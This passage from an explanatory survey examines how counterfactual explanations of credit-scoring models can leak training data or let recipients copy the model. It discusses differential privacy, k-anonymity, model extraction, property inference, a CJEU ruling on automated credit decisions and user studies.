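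The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much counterfactuals leak, but the warning about raw records still holds because it follows from the definition of differential privacy. A better test would apply two explanation methods to the same private model, one that uses the records and one that doesn't, and compare the balanced accuracy of attacks on each.

Pawelczyk and colleagues warned that private training might make recourse harder by moving the decision boundary. On the EEG data, the average distance to a counterfactual hardly varied with ε, staying between 5.78 and 6.22. On the Wi-Fi data, distances were generally larger than for the ordinary model.

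Ezzeddine and colleagues also tried training on fewer records, since a record can't leak from a model that wasn't trained on it. They used active learning, which repeatedly adds the records whose predictions are least certain under the current model. Without differential privacy, the Wi-Fi model needed only 10% of its training data to match the accuracy of the full model. But each record has more influence on a model trained on fewer records, so the people who remain in the data may face a higher risk of exposure.

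### What private recourse costs

*Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (Huang, Swoopes and colleagues, 2023) compares private training with private explanations for logistic regression. Attacks on both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, no better than guessing, in nearly all tests. But with 5,000 training records from Heloc, private training cut the model's accuracy on new records from 85% to 56% at ε = 1 and to 53% at ε = 0.5, which is too close to chance for the model to give useful advice.

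Their alternative, Laplace recourse, leaves the model alone and adds noise to the applicant's predicted probability of approval. It keeps the noisy probability between 0 and 1, converts it to a score f′ and recommends the change

x′ − x = w · (s − f′) / ‖w‖²

Here w is the list of the model's weights and s is the score needed for approval. Huang and colleagues prefer this method because the model stays accurate.

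The noise makes the advice unreliable. It is as likely to raise the probability as to lower it, and whenever it raises it, the recommended change falls short of the boundary, so half of all letters would fail at any ε. Suppose an applicant has a true probability of 0.3 and needs 0.5. At ε = 1, the noisy probability exceeds 0.5 in 41% of cases, and the formula then recommends a change that moves the applicant further from approval. In another 37%, the noisy probability falls below zero, and resetting it to zero produces an enormous recommended change. Huang and colleagues attributed a spike of very large distances in their results to this resetting. The distances came closer to the originals as they raised ε from 5 to 20, but the privacy guarantee offers little protection at those values.

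The privacy claim also has a gap. Huang and colleagues argue that every step after the noise is added is post-processing, but the last step uses the exact weights, which come from ordinary training on the raw data. The noise alters the size of the recommended change but not the proportions between features. If a letter recommends three units of one feature for every unit of another, the recipient knows the weights have a ratio of three to one. The attacks in the study used only distances, so they could not have detected this leak.

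*Simple Steps to Success* (2023) instead adds noise to the direction of the advice. This is possible because its method, StEP, limits how much one record can change that direction. The guarantee is slightly weaker than the one above because it allows a small extra probability of failure, δ. It also does not cover the clustering step that StEP normally uses. Offering an applicant more directions makes recourse more useful but weakens privacy, because k directions multiply ε by k. Three options at ε = 1 each, for example, bring the total to 3.

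### Hiding a record in a group

A lender that wants to keep using real records can make them less specific. Goethals and colleagues propose explanations that are k-anonymous, meaning the quasi-identifiers in each one fit at least k people in the training data. In Lisa's case, their algorithm merges Fiona, who is 24, with the nearest similar approved customer, who is 27. Lisa then learns that she would have got the loan if she were three to six years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $60,000, a description that fits three women in the data.

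But the model in this example rejects single women of 26 and 27 with that income, so the advice is right for only two of the four ages. Goethals and colleagues call the share for which the advice is right the pureness of the explanation, here 50%. Their algorithm, CF-K, tries many small adjustments to the group to keep pureness high and the ranges narrow. The table uses their results to compare CF-K with the more obvious approach of anonymising the whole dataset first, with k = 10. Information loss is the average share of each quasi-identifier's full range that an explanation covers.

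| Dataset | Information loss, CF-K | Information loss, whole dataset | Pureness, CF-K | Pureness, whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.6% | 16% | 99.8% | 90% |
| CMC | 4% | 7% | 93% | 69% |
| German Credit | 21% | 60% | 99% | 91% |
| Heart | 3% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Hospital | 3% | 26% | 91% | 64% |
| Informs | 10% | 36% | 85% | 72% |

CF-K does better because it needs to blur only the records that appear in explanations. Pureness falls as k rises, and Goethals found that explanations for minority groups lose more quality because fewer people resemble members of those groups.

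CF-K offers narrower protection than differential privacy. It leaves private values such as salary exact, so it doesn't hide a person's salary when everyone in the group earns the same amount. Groups can also overlap because CF-K picks neighbours partly at random. Two applicants might receive Fiona's record, one with the age range 24–27 and the other with 22–24. Anyone who compared the letters and recognised that both came from the same record would know that she is 24.

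Using coarser feature ranges makes every explanation less precise from the start. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* describes L2C, which divides each numeric feature into at most four ranges with roughly equal numbers of people. It searches over those ranges and reports the midpoint of the one it chooses. On German Credit, 0.21% of L2C's counterfactuals matched exactly one record in an outside dataset, even when the attacker knew the ranges, compared with 24% for a random-search version of DiCE.

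All of L2C's counterfactuals were valid, but they changed more features than DiCE's did, 39% compared with 12% on German Credit and 54% compared with 11% on Adult. Groups in L2C's output also still shared a single private value in 67% to 72% of cases on German Credit. Removing every counterfactual that was unique in its set protected private values better for most methods but left applicants with far fewer valid options. The researchers designed L2C to prevent re-identification and left membership inference to future work.

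Another option is to use less data to generate each explanation. Small and colleagues proposed a method in 2023 that uses only records near the applicant's path at each step. This keeps most customers' records out of any one explanation. However, it gives no differential privacy guarantee, and the few records it uses may heavily influence the advice. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) instead aims to hide the applicant's details from the institution.

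### Choosing from a public list

Picking an explanation at random from a list that doesn't depend on the private data can make the explanation itself private without adding noise to its numbers. Yao and Zhao do this in *Where Privacy Belongs* (September 2026) for graph neural networks, which classify people or items using the links between them. Here, a counterfactual is a small set of links to delete and features to hide. The links are the private data, since they might represent friendships or payments.

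Yao and Zhao first show the problems with simpler approaches on two networks of scientific papers. Adding noise to the links before explaining changed the model's prediction for 50% to 60% of borderline cases, and 27% to 37% of the resulting counterfactuals failed on the real network. Adding noise to a finished explanation kept the counterfactuals valid, but the stated ε of about 7.2 applied to only one number in the explanation. For the whole explanation, they measured ε values between 256 and 753.

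Their own method, PrivCFS, draws up candidates from public information, such as an old snapshot of the network. It gives each candidate S a score u(S) between 0 and 1, which is high if the change flips the decision on the private network and involves few deletions. It then picks one at random:

Pr(S) ∝ exp(ε · u(S) / 2)

At ε = 8, a candidate that scores 0.9 is 37 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores zero. At ε = 1, it is only 1.6 times as likely. With up to 12 links and 12 features to choose from, there can be 23,621 candidates. Even at ε = 8, a single good one among them would be chosen only about 0.2% of the time, so the method needs many good candidates to work.

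| Cases and share of links that are public | Valid with no privacy noise | Valid at ε = 8 | Valid at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cases, 50% | 15–17% | 14% | 9% |
| Random cases, 70% | 23–25% | 21–22% | 12–13% |
| Borderline cases, 50% | 37–50% | 35–48% | 20–33% |
| Borderline cases, 70% | 57–63% | 53–61% | 31–39% |

Yao and Zhao say that privacy takes away less than any other stage of the process, because at ε = 8 the noise removes little of what the public list makes possible. The table supports this, but ε = 8 only limits an attacker's balanced accuracy to 0.9998. The better evidence for privacy at that setting is their test of the best possible attack on individual links, which had an average AUC of 0.50 and a maximum of 0.59.

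For someone seeking recourse, the low success rates are a bigger problem. The lender can't check each candidate and discard the ones that fail, because the set of possible letters would then depend on the private links and the guarantee would no longer hold. The guarantee also assumes that the model is public, so a lender that trained its model on the private links would need private training as well. With ordinary tabular data, a lender that has already trained its model privately could skip the random choice and search the model directly.

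### Who weighs an explanation against other people's privacy?

European law limits lenders' freedom to withhold explanations to protect their data. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as insufficient. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-203/22.

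In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2025) of 27 February, the court interpreted the GDPR's right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough, but the court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

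If a company believes that this information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't settle that balance in advance. datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* discusses the consequences for Section 4(6) of Austria's Data Protection Act, which generally denied access where it would endanger trade secrets.

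The ruling doesn't set a value for ε or k. A bank whose explanation method returns Fiona's record would face a conflict between Lisa's right to an explanation and Fiona's privacy. But it would struggle to justify refusing Lisa any explanation, because it could tell her how far she was from the model's threshold without using anybody's record.

The requirement to explain what the company actually applied also favours private training over Laplace recourse. If the bank trains its model privately and uses that model to make decisions, an exact counterfactual from the model describes the real decision. Laplace recourse would distort Lisa's explanation with noise that played no part in the bank's decision, so she could hardly use it to challenge the refusal.

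## What can a person who receives an explanation infer about the training data?

The attackers in the last two sections had shadow models or large collections of counterfactuals, but most people who receive an explanation have only a single letter. Suppose the bank tells the applicant, who earns 38 thousand, that he or she would have been approved with an income of 55 thousand. The bank would say this if its data included the mislabelled record at 110 thousand. It would also say this if its data had no errors, with rejected incomes of 20, 30 and 40 thousand and approved incomes of 70, 80 and 90 thousand. The class averages would then be 30 and 80 thousand, and the threshold midway between them would again be 55 thousand.

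### One explanation fits many datasets

Under the bank's rule, any dataset whose two class averages add up to 110 leads to the same advice. Knowing the number of records hardly narrows this down. With three in each class, the six incomes must add up to 330 thousand, but any of them could be higher if another were lower by the same amount. Domingo-Ferrer (2025) similarly notes in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that many different databases may fit the same published statistics. Background knowledge can narrow the possibilities. A recipient who knew five of the six incomes could subtract them from 330 thousand to get the sixth.

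The applicant might draw three conclusions from the letter:

- The model's threshold is 55 thousand.
- The bank's records contain no approved applicant with an income below 55 thousand.
- Earning 17 thousand more would make the applicant likelier to repay.

The conclusion about the model is right for both datasets, as long as the bank's method found the smallest change. If it might have missed a smaller one, the recipient can infer only that the model rejects an income of 38 and approves one of 55, so the threshold could be anywhere in between. The recipient also has to trust that the bank isn't using its explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

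The conclusion about the data is true of the clean dataset but not of the other, because that one includes an approved applicant who earns 50 thousand. The person who received the letter can't tell from it which dataset the bank has.

The conclusion about the world is unsupported in either case. The labels in this example record the bank's past decisions, not whether anyone repaid. Even if they did record repayment, they would show only that people with higher incomes repay more often, not that a raise would change whether this applicant repays.

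### How many explanations does it take to copy a model?

With one feature, a single exact explanation reveals the whole model. A linear model with two features can be almost as easy to copy. Suppose the bank approves anyone for whom 3 × income + 4 × savings is at least 250, with both amounts in thousands. An applicant with an income of 38 and savings of 9 scores 150. The shortest straight-line move to the boundary adds 12 to income and 16 to savings, bringing them to 50 and 25. The applicant can work out the bank's entire rule from this explanation, because the changes are in the ratio 3 to 4, the same as the weights, and the new profile lies exactly on the boundary.

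In practice, most searches stop a little past the boundary, which would shift the copy. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) corrects for this by submitting the counterfactual as a new query and requesting *its* counterfactual. If the first search stops at 50.6 and 25.8, the second should stop equally far on the other side, at 49.4 and 24.2. The midpoint is 50 and 25, as before. The paper proves that one such pair is enough to copy a linear classifier exactly if both searches follow the model's gradient and stop at the same level of confidence. A bank that explains only its refusals would block the second query, because that query is about how an approved applicant could be rejected.

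The distance measure also affects how much the applicant can infer. If the bank's method minimises the sum of absolute changes, it advises the applicant to save 25 thousand more and leave income unchanged. The applicant then learns one point on the boundary but not its slope, and would need a second person's letter to draw the line. With ten features, working out the boundary would take ten suitable letters.

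In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) were the first to study how to copy neural networks from their counterfactual explanations. Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers. They trained target networks on Adult, COMPAS and the records of 29,986 Taiwanese credit card customers. The attacker sent queries, received a decision and a DiCE counterfactual for each, and trained a new network on both. They measured success mainly by fidelity, the share of test records on which the copy and the original agree.

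The table gives the fidelity for Adult when the attacker didn't know the design of the target network and DiCE didn't use the training data.

| What the attacker had | 100 queries | 250 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records from the same population | 89.0% | 92.2% | 93.4% | 94.9% |
| Only the distribution of each feature on its own | 86.2% | 90.0% | 92.1% | 93.5% |
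| No knowledge of the population | 81.6% | 83.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

Fidelity reached 93% on COMPAS and 98% on the credit card data with real records and 1,000 queries. Receiving several counterfactuals per query raised fidelity further. Knowing the network's design made little difference.

Aïvodji and colleagues also trained a copy of the Adult network on 8,059 decisions without counterfactuals, and its fidelity was only 81.3%. They conclude that an attacker who knows nothing about the population does better with counterfactuals than an attacker with real records and eight times as many decisions does without them. But the baseline is suspiciously weak. The copy's accuracy was 76.06%, almost exactly the share of people in Adult who earn $50,000 or less, so it probably gave everyone the same answer. The credit card baseline has the same problem, since its accuracy of 77.86% is about the share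 of customers who did not default.

If so, answering "$50,000 or less" every time would agree with the Adult network on 81.3% of people, and the attacker with no knowledge of the population improved on that by only about three points. The copy made with real records did much better, disagreeing with the original on about 5% of people, while a constant answer would disagree on 19%. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 25 attacks that use explanations, recommend comparing each attack with the same attack minus the explanations. That comparison would show how much the counterfactuals contributed.

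These copies need hundreds of queries partly because a counterfactual lies close to the boundary while the original query may lie far from it. A network trained on a rejected income of 38 and an approved income of 55 may put its boundary at the midpoint, 46.5. If the rejected income had been 10, the midpoint would be 32.5. Wang and colleagues call this decision boundary shift, and their pairs avoid it because both members are close to the boundary. They tested the pairs on two artificial datasets and three real ones, averaging over 100 runs. With few queries, their copies agreed with the original model more often than copies made by the earlier method, but the advantage shrank as the number of queries grew.

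Some models with more complicated boundaries can also be copied exactly. *Cutpurse* (2026) describes an attack that recovers decision trees and random forests by using counterfactuals to search along one feature at a time. Oksuz and colleagues note that its developers checked their copies on points spread evenly over all possible inputs, because a copy can agree with the original on typical customers and still miss a rarely used branch. Such a copy could miss the pocket that approved incomes between 24 and 26 thousand in an earlier example. For many other types of model, according to *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026), nobody has worked out how many queries a complete copy requires.

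Copying a model can also help the people who receive explanations, though banks have reasons to dislike it. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) points out that a formal credit application may affect an applicant's credit score, and that a copy would let people gauge their chances without applying. In *RECAST*, Zhao, Krieger and colleagues (2026) build copies from a limited number of counterfactuals so that outsiders can check a model for unfairness between groups. A bank would struggle to prevent either use. Aïvodji and colleagues argue that monitoring won't catch an attacker who needs only a few hundred ordinary-looking queries and can spread them over several accounts. Queries from several hundred real applicants who pooled their letters would look even more ordinary.

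### Why a copied model is not the dataset

Both loan datasets give a threshold of 55, so even someone with a perfect copy of the bank's model couldn't tell whether the data contains a mislabelled record. More letters from a method that stops at the threshold wouldn't help, because they would all give the same threshold.

The same is true of most simple models. A linear model with ten features has 11 numbers, ten weights and a threshold, while a training set of 10,000 customers with ten features and a label each has 110,000 numbers. Many datasets must therefore produce the same model, or one so similar that no applicant could notice the difference. In a linear support vector machine that separates the classes completely, only the records at the edge of the empty strip between the classes affect the boundary. The bank could move all the other records without changing anyone's advice, as long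 as they stayed on their own side of the strip.

Some models reveal much more about their data. If the bank's model copies the label of the nearest record, a threshold of 45 thousand means that the nearest incomes on either side of it average 45 thousand. Large models can also memorise individual records, and Domingo-Ferrer mentions successful attempts to extract training data from face recognition and language models.

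A copy may also help with other attacks, because the attacker can query it without limit and without the bank noticing. Oksuz and colleagues list membership inference among the attacks that a copy can make possible. But a copy that agrees with 95% of the bank's decisions may be too rough for membership inference, because the attacks in the earlier section relied on small differences in distance to the boundary, and two models can make nearly all the same decisions without sharing those differences.

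### Inferring facts about the whole dataset

Property inference means learning something about the training data as a whole, such as what share of the bank's records describe women, rather than about any one person. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the ratio of genders in a training set as one example. Another is the mood of a company's staff, which an attacker might infer from a spam filter trained on their emails. The property doesn't have to be one of the model's inputs.

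The ratio can leave a trace in the model if the groups differ in some other way. Suppose rejected women earn 25 thousand on average and approved women 55, while the figures for men are 35 and 65. If women make up the same share w of both classes, the bank's threshold is

(35 − 10w + 65 − 10w)/2 = 50 − 10w

The threshold is 47 thousand with 30% women and 43 thousand with 70% women, so the applicant on 38 thousand needs 9 thousand more in the first case and 5 thousand more in the second.

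An outsider wouldn't know this formula, but they could learn the pattern from shadow models. *Lessons Learned* (2022) and Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, describe the usual procedure, which would work like this for the bank:

1. Collect records from a similar population and assemble many training sets, half of them with 30% women and half with 70%.
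2. Train a shadow model on each set.
3. Send the same test applicants to every shadow model and record the outputs.
4. Train another model, called a meta-classifier, to work out from the outputs which ratio a shadow model's data had.
5. Send the test applicants to the bank's model and give its outputs to the meta-classifier.

In this example, the outputs could be the recommended gains, and the meta-classifier would learn to predict "70%" whenever the threshold is below 45. Suppose each class has 50 records and, within each class, incomes have a standard deviation of 10 thousand among women and the same among men. Chance then shifts the threshold by about 1 thousand, and the prediction is correct 98% of the time. With 10 records in each class, it is correct 81% of the time. A larger dataset makes this attack easier because averages become more stable, whereas it usually makes membership inference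 harder.

The meta-classifier can output only the ratios that the attacker considered. If clerical errors had raised the bank's threshold by a few thousand, the attack would return "30%" whatever the true ratio was. The applicant with one letter has the same problem, because different datasets can produce the same outputs.

Most attacks of this kind use the model's ordinary predictions. In one test by Liu and colleagues on an image classifier, the attack was 89% accurate using only the model's outputs and 96% accurate when the attacker also measured how much noise it took to change the model's answers. That measurement is similar to the distance to a counterfactual, so providing counterfactuals might make the attack easier. An attacker who can add records to the training data needs even less information from the model. In *Property Inference from Poisoning* (2021), adding 9–10% poisoned records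 let the attacker infer how common a chosen property was with over 90% accuracy, using only the model's decisions. This worked even for a randomly generated feature unrelated to the model's task.

Allana and colleagues reviewed 57 articles from 2019 to 2024 and knew of no reported property inference attack that used explanations. Nobody appears to have published one since. The closest attempt is *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which studies models that forecast a household's electricity use. It lists property inference among the threats from SHAP values, which score each feature's contribution to a prediction. However, its five tests measure how concentrated the scores are or how similar two explanations are, and none recovers a fact about a dataset. The survey by Oksuz and colleagues covers work up to August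 2026 but deliberately excludes property inference, so the absence of such attacks from it is weak evidence that none exist.

Domingo-Ferrer argues that a successful attack would hardly threaten individuals, because a fact about the whole dataset reveals almost nothing about any one person in it. The exception is a dataset that describes only one or a few people, such as the health measurements on somebody's phone. Liu and colleagues reply, in effect, that facts about a whole dataset can be proprietary information that its owner doesn't want to share. A rival lender could learn from them which customers the bank has concentrated on.

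These views are compatible, since one is about the people in the data and the other mainly about its owner. But experiments by Liu and colleagues give reason to doubt that individuals are always safe. Using the inferred ratio raised the accuracy of a second attack, which predicts a private attribute of a particular person, from 50% to 89% on the same image classifier. The ratio helped membership inference much less, raising accuracy from 63% to 67%. The attack on private attributes also required full access to the model's internals, which an applicant with a few letters would not have.

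### What people conclude from counterfactuals

Experiments suggest that ordinary recipients, who don't train shadow models, often form an impression of the world from the advice they read. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise Tom, an imaginary friend who wants a higher salary. One group only considered nine factors that might be related to salary, such as having an advanced degree, owning an office plant or renting a penthouse. A second group also learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earns less than £30,000. A third group received the prediction and a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

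Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they expected people with each factor to have higher salaries and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to earn more. Compared with the prediction alone, the counterfactuals did not significantly change people's salary expectations (p = 0.36), but they strengthened the recommendations (p < 0.001). So people became more willing to recommend buying an office plant, even though they didn't come to see one as a better sign of a high salary.

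The effect was small. The group people were in accounted for about 3% of the variation in their recommendations (η² = 0.03). The test seems to have treated all 837 ratings (93 people times nine factors) as independent, because the η² matches the reported test statistic with a sample size of 837 but not 93. Ratings by the same person tend to be similar, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-values suggest.

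A second experiment with 271 people found the same pattern. Half of the participants also saw a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that a factor correlated with salary may not cause higher salaries. Among people who received counterfactuals, the note lowered the recommendations (p = 0.01) to about the level of those who saw only the prediction. A bank could add a similar sentence to its letters at almost no cost.

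Another experiment comes closer to testing what people learn about data. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) had 100 novices play a game in which they fed five kinds of plant to a pack of aliens and tried to make the pack grow. A decision tree determined the growth rate. It was trained on artificial data in which plant 2 helped only if the amounts of plants 4 or 5 met certain conditions. After every two feeding decisions, players saw counterfactuals for their recent choices. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, and the other saw counterfactuals chosen from the training examples.

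Players benefited more from the closest counterfactuals than from real training examples, although Kuhl and colleagues had expected the real examples to give players a more accurate picture of the data. The two groups rated their experience about the same. The researchers suggest that people find small changes more plausible, whether or not they match a real record. A simpler reason may also be that the closest counterfactuals show where the model's threshold is. If the bank tells an applicant that 55 thousand would have been enough, the applicant learns the threshold, while a real record at 60 or 70 thousand shows only that the threshold is no higher than that. Real records reveal more about what is in the data, but they can make the model harder to understand.

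Neither experiment asked participants what the training data contained. The players had to discover which plants mattered, and Tom's advisers had to judge what causes a high salary. So we still don't know how well people can infer facts about training data from counterfactuals alone. Researchers could test this by showing people letters based on the two loan datasets and asking whether the bank's records contain a mistake. If the letters give only the distance to the threshold, people should do no better than chance, so it would be worrying if they felt confident.

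### What else would the bank have to disclose?

Certain other facts would let the applicant tell the two loan datasets apart.

| | Data with the mislabelled record | Clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 55 | 55 |
| Gain needed to reach the threshold | 17 | 17 |
| Gain needed to match the nearest approved record that the model also approves | 22 | 32 |
| Average income of rejected and approved applicants | 50 and 60 | 30 and 80 |
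| Highest rejected income | 110 | 40 |
| Largest fall in the gain from removing one record | 10 | 2.5 |

At a minimum, the bank could disclose its explanation method. An applicant who knows that the advice stops at the approval threshold can infer something about the model but should infer nothing about individual records. If the applicant knows that the method returns the nearest approved record, advice to earn 22 thousand more means that someone in the data earns 60 thousand. That rules out the clean dataset, but it also exposes a customer's income.

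Documentation of the dataset would help more. The averages alone distinguish the two cases, and a rejected income of 110 thousand would make almost anyone suspicious. In a dataset this small, such figures also reveal individual records. A bank with thousands of customers could publish averages and percentiles with much less risk, but one bad record would barely change them.

The last row of the table is the most useful to someone who suspects an error, because it shows how much the advice depends on a single record. The bank could tell the applicant that removing one record would reduce the recommended gain from 17 to 7, without describing the record. But someone who also knew that the bank had four rejected applicants with an average income of 50, and that the approved average was 60, could work out that the other three rejected applicants average 30, and so that the removed record's income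 is 4 × 50 − 3 × 30 = 110. Showing the applicant the record itself would be worse for privacy. Allana and colleagues describe explanations that display influential training examples as a direct breach of privacy, and note that such explanations tend to expose people with unusual records.

Even if a record has a large influence on the threshold, that doesn't prove its label is wrong. A real applicant with an income of 110 thousand, whom the bank turned down for some other reason, would have the same effect as a mislabeled record. The person who received the explanation could ask the bank or a regulator to check the original file and report whether the label was wrong, without revealing whose record it was.
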